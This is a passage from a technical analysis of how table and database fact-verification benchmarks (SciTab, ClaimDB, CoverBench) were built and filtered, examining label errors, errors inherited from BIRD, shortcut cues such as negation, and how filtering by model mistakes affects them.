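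The checking removed more than half of the candidates. It kept 457 of the 872 original claims as supported, 411 of the 872 reversed claims as refuted, and 356 of the 900 candidates for "not enough info".

The false claims don't rely much on plain negation. In a sample of 60, 42% gave a wrong result for a calculation and 33% used the wrong word for an approximate amount. The second group is more varied than claims containing "not", but its labels are less certain. For example, "The Harbour line grew slightly" is false only if 27.6% is more than slight growth, which can't be determined from the table.

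For comparison, Lu and colleagues found that 85 of 100 refuted claims in SciFact were made simply by adding a negation word. Unless negation is also common under the other labels, these added words should have been an easy cue for the word classifier of Usmanova and colleagues, but it was worse than chance at recognising SciFact's refuted claims.

Captions and background matter more in SciTab than in Wikipedia tables. When researchers broke 100 SciTab claims into 476 reasoning steps, 12.1% of the steps needed information from the caption or the article. For example, to check one claim about productivity, the reader has to know that the "Prod." column contains productivity.

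Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Table-Text Alignment*, went back to the 868 supported and refuted claims. They wanted to mark the cells that decide each one, which forced them to check whether any cells did. Four of the researchers sorted the claims as follows:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good: the table clearly supports or refutes the claim | 444 | 51% |
| Revised: the claim needed rewording | 81 | 9% |
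| Do nothing: unclear, malformed or not supported by the table | 343 | 40% |

Nearly half of the claims were therefore unusable as they stood, even though the dataset had already been through two annotators and a review. Ho and colleagues dropped another 66 claims because an annotator had marked every cell as necessary, and 6 because of missing values, which left 372. CoverBench also rejected SciTab.

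The 343 claims are not all wrongly labelled. The researchers describe five kinds of problem, without saying how common each is, and their appendix has an example of each:

- In one table, the conversion to text merged a column heading with the value below it, so that layer 0 and an accuracy of 87.9 became "0 87.9".
- Another table has columns named B and C, which stand for two measures of translation quality, BLEU and CHRF++. A claim about BLEU points is correct, but neither the table nor its caption explains the letters.
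- One claim merely says that a table lists the scores of different models. It is true and tests nothing.
- Some claims use words such as "significant", which could mean either large or confirmed by a statistical test.
- One claim begins with "It", and the reader can't tell which model it refers to.

The first two are faults in the evidence, and better tables would fix them. The last two make a claim ambiguous. For the claim about BLEU points, "not enough info" is a correct reading of the table, but it counts as an error.

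Model scores suggest that the bad claims make SciTab look harder than it is, but comparing scores across studies can overstate the effect. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on 100 of the cleaned claims was 88.0 when it reasoned step by step. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 55.1% for GPT-4o on all 868 claims, also with step-by-step reasoning. The 33-point gap can't come from the discarded claims alone. If GPT-4o got 88% of the 372 good claims right, it would have to get only about 30% of the other 496 right to average 55.1%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Differences in the prompts or in how the researchers counted answers must explain part of the gap. The gap between the two studies is about 18 points for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

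*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* manually checks 20 mistakes that Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, made on SciTab when it wrote Python code to verify claims. The researchers attributed 14 of the 20 to the dataset, citing subjective or underspecified claims, information missing from the table, or wrong labels. When the same model used database queries instead, they attributed only 7 of 20 mistakes to the dataset, because the model made more reasoning mistakes. The share of errors caused by dataset problems therefore depends on the verifier, and it should rise as verifiers improve.

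Zhang, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write new claims from the collection of computer science tables that SciTab used, and people checked the output. GPT-4o scored 90.3% on these claims. The prompt asked for precise claims without vague expressions, which probably made the labels clearer. But part of GPT-4o's score may come from having written the claims itself.

### ClaimDB

Theologitis and colleagues built their benchmark, ClaimDB, from BIRD rather than from tables taken from papers. BIRD tests whether a model can translate a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each BIRD example has a question, a human-written query and sometimes a note of background knowledge, such as what a code in a column means. A claim in ClaimDB comes with 11.3 tables and 4.6 million records on average, or about 110 million tokens of text. This is too much for a model to read, so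 a verifier has to write its own queries.

The researchers began with about 11,000 examples and kept the roughly 6,500 whose query combined a lot of data and returned no more than ten rows. They ran each query to get the answer, then discarded the query and treated the answer as correct.

GPT-5 then wrote the claims from the question, the answer and any background note. One prompt cast it as an honest spokesperson and asked for one to three claims that the answer supported. Another cast it as a misleading spokesperson and asked for one to three claims that the answer ruled out. A third asked for up to five claims that nobody could settle from the database, of three types:

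- Out-of-schema claims involve something that the database doesn't record, such as homeschooling in a database of school enrolments.
- Subjective claims express an opinion, for example that one town has the most nurturing schools.
- Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened if something had been different.

The result was roughly 14,000 entailed, 19,000 contradicted and 28,000 unanswerable claims.

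Three smaller models from companies other than OpenAI, Phi-4, grok-3-mini and mistral-small, judged every claim. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because models tend to favour their own writing. Each judge saw the question, the recorded answer, the claim and its label, and assessed whether the label was right and whether the claim made sense on its own. For unanswerable claims, the judges also checked the category and looked for schema leakage, meaning table or column names that GPT-5 had copied into the claim and that would help a verifier. The researchers prompted the judges to answer "no" if unsure about a label, and discarded a claim if even one judge objected to it.

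| Fault | Claims flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | 5.6% |
| Not self-contained | 1.7% |
| Schema leakage (unanswerable claims only) | 11% |
| Wrong category (unanswerable claims only) | 5% |

The judges removed about 14% of the claims, leaving 53,368. Based on the rounded counts, they discarded about 8% of the entailed claims and 13% of the contradicted ones. This fits the pattern in other datasets, where false claims are harder to make than true ones.

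Most of the 5.6% were probably false alarms. Doctoral-level annotators found no wrong labels in the 150 claims they checked, whereas a true rate of 5.6% would have produced about eight. The judges rejected all four claims in that sample that had other faults, but a panel that catches only half of all faulty claims would catch all four about 6% of the time. Because none of the four had a wrong label, the test can't show whether the judges recognise wrong labels.

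Many of the unanswerable claims were also too obviously unanswerable. GPT-5 used a question about crime in Chicago's Central district to write the claim that the district's police commander has a law degree from an Illinois university. A verifier can tell without looking that a crime database won't contain this. GPT-5 also used the question to write the claim that crimes there disproportionately involve tourists, which a verifier would have to handle by checking whether the database records anything about victims.

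Theologitis and colleagues separated the two kinds by using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to measure how similar each claim was to the question and answer behind it. The tourist claim scored 0.869 and the law degree claim 0.798. For the test sets, they took out-of-schema and counterfactual claims only from the most similar quarter. Each of the two test sets has about 1,000 claims, with a third for each label and equal numbers of the three unanswerable types.

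GPT-5-mini, the best-performing model in ClaimDB's tests, scored 36.7% without access to the database and 82.7% when it could run queries. Chance is a third. The near-chance score is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised the databases, but weak evidence about cues in the wording, since the model wasn't trained on ClaimDB's claims. Its macro-F1 without the database was 25.3, below the 33 expected from random guessing, so it probably used at least one of the three labels very little. It may have answered "not enough info" most of the time because it couldn't see the data.

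Shortcut cues could well exist, because the similarity filter selects claims by topic, and a counterfactual claim on the right topic is still worded as a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A program that recognised every counterfactual and subjective claim by its wording, and labelled everything else contradicted, would not need to open the database. On a test set of 999 claims, it would correctly label the 222 counterfactual and subjective claims and the 333 contradicted ones, for an accuracy of 55.6%. That would beat 17 of the 30 models that Theologitis and colleagues tested with database access. Recognising an opinion is a legitimate part of the task, but it doesn't test reasoning over millions of records.

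The contradicted claims may also contain a shortcut cue. GPT-5's prompt included one worked example with three false claims. Two of them use negation (a school district "did not lead" a ranking, and a district is "no longer among" the best), while none of the sample true claims do. If GPT-5 copied this pattern, negation would predict the label. Training a classifier on the claims alone could test for this.

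### Errors inherited from BIRD

Theologitis and colleagues say label errors are rare because GPT-5 can easily write claims from a correct answer. Their checks support this point about GPT-5's writing. They also acknowledge that any error in BIRD carries over into ClaimDB, and that the judges were instructed to treat the recorded answer as true. If the recorded answer is that the ferry lines carried 82,000 passengers in 2023, the judges will approve a claim with that figure even if the figure is wrong, no matter how many judges there are.

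The number of wrong labels therefore depends on how many errors BIRD contains. To limit them, the researchers made their test sets only from BIRD's development set, which others had already worked on correcting, but auditors keep finding errors there. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had an AI agent test each query against its database, and SQL experts then checked every problem it reported. They worked mainly on Mini-Dev, an official selection of about 500 development examples, and also corrected 100 random examples from the full development set. *MCI-SQL* (2026), which introduces a system for writing queries, includes 412 corrections to the development set.

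| Audit | Examples | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier expert audit of Mini-Dev, cited by Jin and Zhu | 498 | 32% |
| Earlier audit of financial questions, cited by Jin and Zhu | not given | 49% |
| *MCI-SQL*, development set | 1,534 | 27% |
| Jin and Zhu, Mini-Dev | 498 | 53% |
| Jin and Zhu, random development examples | 100 | 48% |

The rates differ partly because some auditors checked more carefully than others and partly because they counted different things. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as faults, and these affect 78 of their 263 faulty examples. At least 185 of the 498 examples (37%) have some other fault. In the random sample, they corrected the query in 41 of 100 cases.

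The faults that do the most damage to claim labels are queries that return a wrong answer. One common mistake was to count rows without removing duplicates, so that the query counts the same person several times. A claim that repeats the inflated number is then labelled "entailed" even though it is false. ClaimDB may be especially prone to such errors, because its first filter favours queries that count, sort or join tables, and many of the mistakes in the audits involve these operations.

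Other queries return an incomplete answer. *SALUS* (2026), an audit that lists 134 incorrect queries in part of the development set, gives the example of a question about the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. Several accounts qualify, but the query returns only one. A claim that names this account may still pass as true. But if GPT-5 writes a "contradicted" claim that names another qualifying account, the label is wrong because that claim is also true.

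Some faulty queries still return the right answer. In one BIRD question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, the query sorts lap times as text, which places a time of 11 minutes before one of 2 minutes. The database contained no lap that long, so the error did not affect the answer. Jin and Zhu had to add such a lap to expose the mistake, and they changed the data in this way for 6 of their 100 examples.

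Wrong background notes are more complicated. Several BIRD questions about Californian schools refer to grades 1 through 12, but the note equates these grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. Theologitis and colleagues illustrate their method with a question that also refers to grades 1 through 12, and the entailed claim that GPT-5 wrote from it refers to K-12 enrolment. If the query behind it used the K-12 column, as the one printed by Jin and Zhu does, GPT-5's rewording happened to make the claim correct. A claim that kept the original phrase could have been false. Even then, many of ClaimDB's verifiers would probably make the same substitution and agree with the label, because they receive the background notes.

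Inherited errors should mostly affect the entailed claims. If the recorded answer is wrong, a claim that repeats it is false but labeled entailed. A claim that gives some third answer is usually still false, so its contradicted label stays correct, although a claim that only denies the recorded answer becomes true. The model scores fit this pattern. GPT-5-mini gave the recorded label to 95.2% of the contradicted claims but only 75.4% of the entailed ones. It hardly ever answered "not enough info" to either kind, so it must have labeled about 80 of the 333 entailed claims as contradicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash show the same imbalance.

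The 80 labels may still be correct, because a verifier that makes a mistake in its own query will also get a number that doesn't match the claim, and so reject a true claim. The same mistake seldom changes the verdict on a false claim, since the wrong number usually doesn't match that either. Wrong labels and faulty verifier queries therefore produce the same pattern, and someone has to check the claims against the database to tell them apart. When Jin and Zhu corrected their 100 examples, the accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 cases, correcting only the recorded query changed CHESS's answer from wrong to right, and in 11 of these CHESS's query for the original question already matched the corrected one.

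The scores suggest a rough upper limit on the share of wrong labels. Gemini 3 Flash matched 79.9% of the entailed labels, and it would match a wrong one only if it repeated the annotator's mistake or if the claim was too vague for the mistake to matter. If that seldom happens, at most about a fifth of the entailed labels are wrong. By the same reasoning, GPT-5-mini's score implies a limit of about 5% for contradicted claims. Each label covers a third of the test claims, so inherited errors could affect up to about 8% of the test set. The limit would be higher if models often repeat the annotators' mistakes, and Jin and Zhu did find systems that failed to remove duplicates in the same places.

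## How CoverBench was built and filtered

Jacovi and colleagues built CoverBench at Google Research in 2024 from nine datasets, whereas ClaimDB takes all its questions from one. They started with eleven but dropped one because too many of its labels were wrong and another because conversion had made it too easy. They found a negation cue in a third but kept the dataset because they believed filtering had removed the problem.

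The finished benchmark has 733 claims, each of which should be hard for at least one of five reasons: the verifier may have to read a table, read a long text, calculate something, know a specialist field or combine several steps. The builders included as many combinations of these as they could. They argue that people should expect more of a verifier than of a model that answers the original question, because the verifier only has to choose between two labels for a given claim.

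### Nine sources

Five of the nine sources are question-answering datasets that record only correct answers, so the builders had to find false claims for them. The other four already had false claims, or yes/no answers that the builders could invert.

| Source | Evidence | True | False | Origin of the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | Wikipedia pages with tables | 68 | 53 | Source dataset |
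| PubMedQA | Biomedical abstracts | 67 | 52 | Yes/no answers, some possibly inverted |
| FinQA | Financial reports with a table | 67 | 50 | Wrong model answers |
| TabFact | Wikipedia tables | 63 | 49 | Source dataset |
| ContractNLI | Non-disclosure agreements | 38 | 51 | Source dataset |
| MultiHiertt | Long financial reports with several tables | 35 | 25 | Wrong model answers |
| HybridQA | Wikipedia tables and text | 24 | 19 | Wrong model answers |
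| QRData | Large statistical tables | 23 | 17 | Wrong model answers |
| TACT | Short texts from many fields | 18 | 14 | Wrong model answers |

These counts follow from the percentages that Jacovi and colleagues published. They add up to the 403 true and 330 false claims listed in *CAAFC* (2026), which describes an automated fact-checker and tests it on the whole benchmark. Wrong model answers therefore account for 125 of the 330 false claims, or 38%.

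CoverBench uses information in the source datasets to select harder examples. FinQA includes the calculation behind each answer, so CoverBench keeps only questions with at least two steps. It takes the statistics questions from QRData and the claims from FEVEROUS that need a table and also either a calculation or several steps. TabFact has no such information, so CoverBench uses hand-picked claims that depend on more than one cell. Unlike the other datasets, ContractNLI tests the same 17 standard statements against many contracts, so the 89 claims taken from it have at most 17 different wordings.

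The evidence averages 3,500 tokens overall, with source averages from 314 for TACT to 19,297 for HybridQA. For most sources, the builders converted each table to HTML, JSON or Markdown, chosen at random, to make the evidence less similar to copies that may be in models' training data. Several claims can share the same evidence, sometimes with the table in a different format.

Jacovi and colleagues print one example from each source, but the one listed under FinQA doesn't come from a financial report. Its evidence is a table from a paper about word embeddings, and the claim compares precision and recall on two text collections. It looks like an item from SciTab, one of the two datasets that the builders dropped. This may be a mistake only in the list of examples, but if the data contains the same mistake, some of the 117 claims counted under FinQA are really SciTab claims.

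### Rewriting the questions

CoverBench used several language models, including Llama-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b, two open models from 2023, to turn question-answer pairs into statements. The prompt contained one worked example, about the population of Europe to the nearest million. People then checked every statement, and the builders rewrote by hand any that the model had converted incorrectly.

This check was more thorough than most converted datasets have had, but it produced no error rate. Jacovi and colleagues describe the task as very simple and report that all the models did it well. They didn't count the statements they had to replace, so their results can't be compared with the 10% of bad rewrites that Yotkova and colleagues counted.

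Some awkward statements passed the check. The printed HybridQA claim gives Ethiopia's finishing time at the 1998 half-marathon championships and ends with the phrase "southeast of the country". The phrase was presumably part of a clue in the original question, but here it doesn't attach to anything. A reader may ignore it and judge the time, or may decide that the evidence doesn't support the whole claim. The MultiHiertt claim that two amounts "exceeded the average of Amount for Credit Card (a)" in 2012 is also hard to follow. Two examples out of nine are too few for an estimate, and the builders may have chosen them for other reasons, but they suggest that the reviewers accepted clumsy wording if the meaning seemed recoverable.

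### Collecting wrong answers

For the five question-answering datasets, the builders put the questions to GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7b and gemma-1.1-7b, a small open model from Google. They wanted false claims based on mistakes that models really make, which should be harder to recognise than random substitutions. The models wrote long answers, so another prompt reduced each to its final term, such as "$50". Mistakes in this step rarely make a label wrong, because a claim that uses an intermediate figure instead of the final one is usually still false.

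The next step was to decide whether each answer was wrong. The builders compared it with the recorded answer in two ways, and counted it as wrong only if both comparisons found a difference:

- The first was a string match that ignored capital letters. For numbers, it also converted percentages and removed currency signs and commas.
- The second was a judgement by Mixtral-8x7b on whether the two terms were equivalent. Its instructions gave "12%" and "0.12" as an example of equivalent terms, and "2 thousand dollars" and "$2,000" as another.

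The recorded answer to the ferry question is 90,000. The string match would accept "90000", and the judge should accept "90 thousand". An answer of 91,000 would fail both comparisons and become a false claim. Requiring an answer to fail both keeps correct answers in an unusual format from being labelled false, as they would be with a string match alone.

Jacovi and colleagues checked 100 of Mixtral's comparisons by hand and found no mistakes, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. More importantly, the comparison prompt contained only the two terms, without the question or the evidence. Mixtral would correctly label "Harbour" and "North" as different, even if the question asked for any line that grew and both did. The prompt also tells Mixtral to treat different values as not equivalent, so 89,930 counts as different from 90,000, whether or not the question asked for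 rounding.

Neither comparison can detect a mistake in the recorded answer, so a model's correct answer can still be labelled as a false claim. Such errors should make up the largest share of the false claims from GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models. GPT-4o supplied 36 of the 125 false claims, Mixtral 61 and gemma 28, so an audit for these errors could start with GPT-4o's 36.

### From 7,000 examples to 733

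These steps produced roughly 7,000 examples. The builders wanted a smaller set that was difficult, that models were unlikely to have memorised, and that would show differences between models.

Keeping only the examples that models appear to get wrong would select for wrong labels as well as difficult claims. Suppose that 350 of the 7,000 labels (5%) are wrong, and that a model given the evidence judges 80% of claims correctly. It would make 1,330 real mistakes on the 6,650 correctly labelled claims, and its 280 correct judgements on the other 350 would also be counted as mistakes. Of these 1,610 examples, 17% would have wrong labels. Keeping only the examples that two such models both appear to get wrong would raise the share to 46%, if their mistakes are independent.

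Jacovi and colleagues therefore hid the evidence and kept examples that models got wrong from the claim alone. A model given only "The three lines carried 82,000 passengers in 2023" can't add up the column, so there is no particular reason for its answer to differ from a mistaken label. If it guesses, its answer will differ from the label on about half of the mislabelled claims and half of the correctly labelled ones, and the share of wrong labels will stay at 5%. Without the evidence, a model can get a claim right only through luck, a shortcut or a memorised fact. Dropping the claims that models get right should therefore reduce both shortcuts and memorisation.

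CoverBench kept an example only if two models of similar ability, Mixtral-8x7b and Starling-LM-7B, both got it wrong. This makes lucky guesses more likely to remove good examples than filtering with one model would, although the stated reason for the rule was to make this less likely. If both models guess at random, each has a 50% chance of being right, so at least one is right on three quarters of the examples, and those are removed. A single model would remove only half. The second model does make the filter a stricter test for shortcuts. A claim that each model can guess correctly 90% of the time has a 10% chance of surviving one model, but only a 1% chance of surviving two independent ones.

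The builders also selected examples on which the two models disagreed. When two verifiers give different labels to the same claim, exactly one of them matches the recorded label, so only these claims can make their scores differ. A builder can find them without looking at the recorded labels, so a wrong label doesn't directly make an example more likely to be chosen.

Jacovi and colleagues don't explain how the two rules fit together or report how many examples each rule selected. No claim can meet both rules when the models see only the claim, because with only two labels, two models that are both wrong can't disagree. The models may have disagreed when they had the evidence, or each rule may have supplied a separate group of examples.

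The final size of 733 examples weakly suggests that the filter kept only examples that met both conditions. If both models guess from the claim alone, both will be wrong on about 25% of examples. If each is right about 60% of the time with the evidence, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 48%. Requiring both conditions would leave 12% of the 7,000, or 840 examples, while accepting either would leave more than 4,000. But a larger set may well have been cut down afterwards, for instance to balance the sources, so the closeness of 840 to 733 could be a coincidence.

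CoverBench's builders probably balanced the labels at some point. In eight of the nine sources, between 55.8% and 58.3% of the claims are true, which is too uniform to be an accident across such different datasets. ContractNLI is the exception, with 42.7%. CoverBench describes the overall distribution as balanced but doesn't mention a target or a method. Anyone repeating the selection on a new dataset would have to guess how to balance the labels, as well as the order of the two rules.

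### Ten claims from each dataset

The builders also read ten random claims from each dataset to check whether people could solve them and whether the labels were right. They found at most one wrong label in each sample, except in the dataset they dropped because of its wrong labels. It isn't clear whether the samples came from the 7,000 examples or from the selected ones.

A sample of ten claims can identify a very bad dataset but can't show that a dataset is good. If 15% of a dataset's labels were wrong, ten random claims would contain no more than one wrong label over half the time. The builders read 90 claims from the nine remaining sources and found between zero and nine wrong labels, but they didn't publish the total. Depending on that total, a perfect verifier would score between about 90% and 100%.

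CoverBench dropped SciTab for its "high level of label noise" but gives no number. Ho and colleagues later set aside 40% of SciTab's claims, which supports the decision. At that rate, a random sample of ten claims will contain at least two faulty ones about 95% of the time.

The other dropped dataset was REVEAL, which tests whether verifiers can find faults in a model's chain of reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues report that converting it introduced an artifact that made it easier. They knew the source well, since REVEAL and CoverBench have the same lead author, but they don't identify the artifact or give scores from before and after conversion. Another builder who wants to use REVEAL therefore can't learn from this case what to avoid. Seo and colleagues included 100 REVEAL claims from a different collection in their own benchmark. A claim-only classifier could show whether those claims contain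 a shortcut, but without a description of the artifact nobody can tell whether it is the same one.

Converting PubMedQA also made it easier, because its negated claims were more often not entailed, but the builders kept it. Jacovi and colleagues credit claim-only sampling with neutralising this cue. That could happen if both models tended to reject negated claims when they had no evidence. The builders would then drop the false negated claims, which the models would get right, and keep the true ones, which they would get wrong.

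CoverBench doesn't report how many claims contained a negation, before or after the selection, or how those claims were split between the labels. Even with those counts, a weak cue would be hard to rule out with only 119 claims. If 30 of them contained a negation and negation had nothing to do with the label, about 13 of the 30 would be false, but chance could easily produce as many as 18. Labeling all 30 false would then be right 60% of the time, and this sample would be too small to show whether the correlation was real.

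It is also unclear why CoverBench treated PubMedQA and REVEAL differently. It used claim-only sampling on PubMedQA, and the result was considered satisfactory, but the paper doesn't mention whether this was tried on REVEAL first. If it was tried and failed, reporting the failure would have documented a conversion artifact that the filter couldn't remove.

### How much harder the selection made it

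To measure the effect of the selection, Jacovi and colleagues compared the final set with a random sample of the same size. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and the scores are macro-F1:

| Model | Random sample | Selected claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8 | 62.1 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.0 | 57.0 | −5.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 61.1 | 54.2 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.8 | 54.5 | −3.3 |
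| Mixtral-8x7B (seed model) | 59.6 | 49.0 | −10.6 |
| Starling-7B (seed model) | 58.2 | 52.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B (seed model) | 48.5 | 46.1 | −2.4 |

The four models that weren't used to build the benchmark lost between 3.3 and 6.9 points. With 733 claims in each sample, a difference of up to about five points for one model could be due to chance. The larger drops are probably real. All four models scored lower, which supports this, although their results aren't independent because they were tested on the same samples.

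Mixtral's score fell the most between the random sample and the selected claims, as one would expect from its role. It supplied nearly half of the false answers, decided whether answers matched the key, and helped to choose the final examples. It scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on the random sample but more than five points lower on the selected claims. CoverBench marks the scores of Mixtral and the other two seed models as unreliable. Gemma, which supplied false answers but took no part in the selection, lost only 2.4 points, though its score was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

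The selection doesn't seem to have made differences between models clearer, which was its aim. The four outside models' scores spanned 11.0 points on the random sample but only 7.9 on the selected claims. Yi-1.5-34B led Gemini 1.5 Flash by 3.3 points on the random sample but trailed it by 0.3 on the selected claims. Choosing claims on which Mixtral and Starling disagree guarantees that the claims separate those two models, but other models can have different weaknesses.

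Most of CoverBench's difficulty existed before the selection. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the 2024 tests, scored only 68.8 on claims chosen at random from the 7,000. Converting open questions to two labels hadn't made these claims easy, at least for the models of the time.

### Scores in 2024 and later

On the full benchmark in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 59.9 when it answered directly and 62.1 when it reasoned first. Llama-2-70b scored 52.6 with reasoning, and two classifiers trained on natural language inference data scored 43.7 and 48.2. Random guessing gives about 50. Since 403 of the 733 claims are true, always answering "true" gives 35.5. Jacovi and colleagues list 0 for this baseline, which must be a mistake.

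Some of the low scores may reflect missing evidence rather than poor reasoning. When the evidence exceeded a model's input limit and that limit could not be extended, the builders cut text from the beginning. Llama 2 models can read about 4,000 tokens at once, and the average evidence is longer than that in four of the nine sources. The cut text could have included the relevant table.

Newer scores on the released claims come from Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check a claim by asking and answering a series of smaller questions. They compared it with other verifiers on CoverBench and on nine other datasets. The scores are balanced accuracy:

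| Verifier | CoverBench | Average on nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, asking itself sub-questions | 68.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, splitting the claim into parts | 64.2 | 86.5 |
| DecomposeRL-7B | 62.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning step by step | 59.7 | 83.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 54.6 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly | 52.5 | 83.7 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because a verifier that favours one label loses more under macro-F1 than under balanced accuracy. Always answering "true", for example, gives a balanced accuracy of 50 but a macro-F1 of 35.5. GPT-4.1-mini has still very likely passed the 2024 results. Because it is a small model from 2025, its score of 68.6 is a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could score.

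A higher figure, a macro-F1 of 75.1 for OpenAI's o1 model, comes from 238 CoverBench claims that Seo and colleagues had filtered and partly relabelled, not from the released set. They also found duplicates in the released set.

CoverBench was the hardest dataset for every verifier in the table. Its difficulty seems to come at least partly from claims that take several steps to check, as the builders intended. Reasoning step by step raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on CoverBench by 7.2 points but made almost no difference to its average on the other nine datasets. Wrong labels can't explain this gain, since better reasoning doesn't help a verifier match a mistaken label.

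CoverBench is only partly unfamiliar to the model trained by Roy Dipta and colleagues, although they count it as unfamiliar. They drew their training claims from a collection that includes FEVEROUS and claims made from PubMedQA, which together supply 240 of CoverBench's 733 claims. They removed training claims that closely matched test claims, so the model probably didn't see the same items, but it could still have learned the style of those sources.

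The same overlap shows that CoverBench's claims differ from ordinary samples of their sources. In tests by Roy Dipta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly, scored 93.5% on FEVEROUS and 84.1% on the PubMedQA claims. If it had done equally well on the 240 CoverBench claims from those sources, its overall score of 52.5% would mean it got only about 35% on the other 493, well below the 50% expected from guessing. So it must have done much worse on the 240 claims too. The builders chose FEVEROUS claims that need tables and several steps, and supplied evidence averaging about 5,200 tokens, which would explain part of the difference. But PubMedQA's abstracts are short, and the builders don't mention choosing its questions for complexity. If its CoverBench claims are much harder, the most likely reason is that the claim-only and disagreement rules either removed easy claims or selected ones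 with doubtful labels.

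## What filtering does to shortcut cues and wrong labels

A filter that keeps the examples models get wrong may also collect wrong labels, depending on why the models failed. They may have guessed, recalled a fact that conflicts with a mistaken label, or relied on a cue in the wording.

### Wrong labels among the claims that models miss

The earlier illustration with CoverBench's 7,000 examples, in which the filtering models saw the evidence, is one case of a general formula. Suppose that a share *n* of the labels are wrong (5% in the table below) and that a filtering model judges a share *a* of the claims correctly. It then appears to miss a correctly labelled claim with probability 1 − *a* and a mislabelled one with probability *a*. If the filter keeps only claims that *k* such models all appear to miss, and their mistakes are independent, the share of wrong labels among the kept claims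 is

*n a*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*n a*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

| Illustrative filtering model | Correct judgements | Wrong labels, one model | Wrong labels, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without the evidence | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Remembers some facts, without the evidence | 70% | 11% | 22% |
| Reads the evidence | 80% | 17% | 46% |
| Remembers most facts, without the evidence | 90% | 32% | 81% |

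Real models share some of their mistakes, so the result for two models would usually fall between the last two columns.

Jacovi and colleagues' case for claim-only sampling assumes the conditions in the first row, and it weakens as models memorize more facts. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 81% of a small sample of AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence, so filtering such claims with it would collect wrong labels about as fast as filtering with a weaker model that sees the evidence. Claim-only filtering would be safer for claims about an obscure company's accounts, which a model is less likely to have memorized.

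A model can also beat chance by following a cue, but filtering out the claims whose labels it predicts then doesn't concentrate wrong labels in the same way. Suppose an annotator wrongly records "yes" for "Does the drug reduce pain?" and the builder inverts the answer. The claim "The drug does not reduce pain" is then true but labelled false. A model that treats negation as a sign of falsehood predicts that label, so the filter drops the claim along with the correctly labelled ones that fit the rule. If wrong labels are equally common among claims that fit the rule and claims that break it, they still make up 5% of the claims that remain. A high claim-only score before filtering is therefore a sign that the filtered set will have a higher share of wrong labels only if the score comes from remembered facts.

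### How a filter can reverse a cue

A filter can do more to a cue than weaken it. Take the earlier set of 100 claims, in which the rule "negation means false" is right 80 times, and keep only the claims that the rule gets wrong:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negated, false | 40 | 0 |
| Negated, true | 10 | 10 |
| Not negated, false | 10 | 10 |
| Not negated, true | 40 | 0 |

The opposite rule, "negation means true", now labels all 20 remaining claims correctly. The filter has turned a strong cue into a perfect one.

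No real model follows such a rule all the time. Suppose instead that a model follows it on a share *q* of the claims and guesses on the rest. It misses (1 − *q*)/2 of the claims that fit the rule and (1 + *q*)/2 of those that break it. Keeping its errors changes the share of negated claims that are false, which was 80% at the start:

| Share of claims on which a model follows the rule | Negated claims that are false, one model | Same, two independent models |
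|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 64% |
| 1/3 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

With one model, the cue disappears at *q* = 0.6, where the filter keeps eight negated false claims and eight negated true ones. If the filter keeps only claims that two models both get wrong, the cue disappears at *q* = 1/3. Two models with *q* = 0.6 would leave a cue exactly as strong as the original but in the opposite direction.

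The balance point also depends on the strength of the original cue. If a share *s* of the negated claims are false, and the cue is equally strong for claims without a negation, filtering with one model removes the cue at *q* = 2*s* − 1. PubMedQA's mix of "yes" and "no" answers would give a cue that is right 62% of the time, which one model would balance at *q* = 0.24 and two models at about *q* = 0.12. So the claim-only step could have neutralised CoverBench's negation cue, as Jacovi and colleagues report, but only if their two models had a weak habit of about the right size. A builder doesn't choose *q* and can't work it out from the finished set, so the only way to know how much of the cue remains is to count the negated claims under each label after filtering.

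### Balancing by cue and label

A builder who knows the cue can remove it without a filtering model. From the same 100 claims, the builder keeps all 10 negated true claims and all 10 false claims without a negation, then draws 10 at random from the 40 negated false claims and 10 from the 40 true claims without a negation. Negation no longer predicts the label in the resulting 40 claims. The builder can also keep all 100 claims and average a verifier's accuracy over the four groups, so that each group counts equally. This average is about as precise as accuracy measured on 64 equally weighted claims, rather than 40.

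Schuster and colleagues applied the same idea to FEVER's training data for many phrases at once. Their method gives extra weight to claims in which a giveaway phrase appears with a label unusual for that phrase. It chooses weights that lower each phrase's largest share under any one label, with a penalty on large weights. Weighting reduced the share of training claims with "did not" that were refuted from 83% to 35%, close to an even split over three labels.

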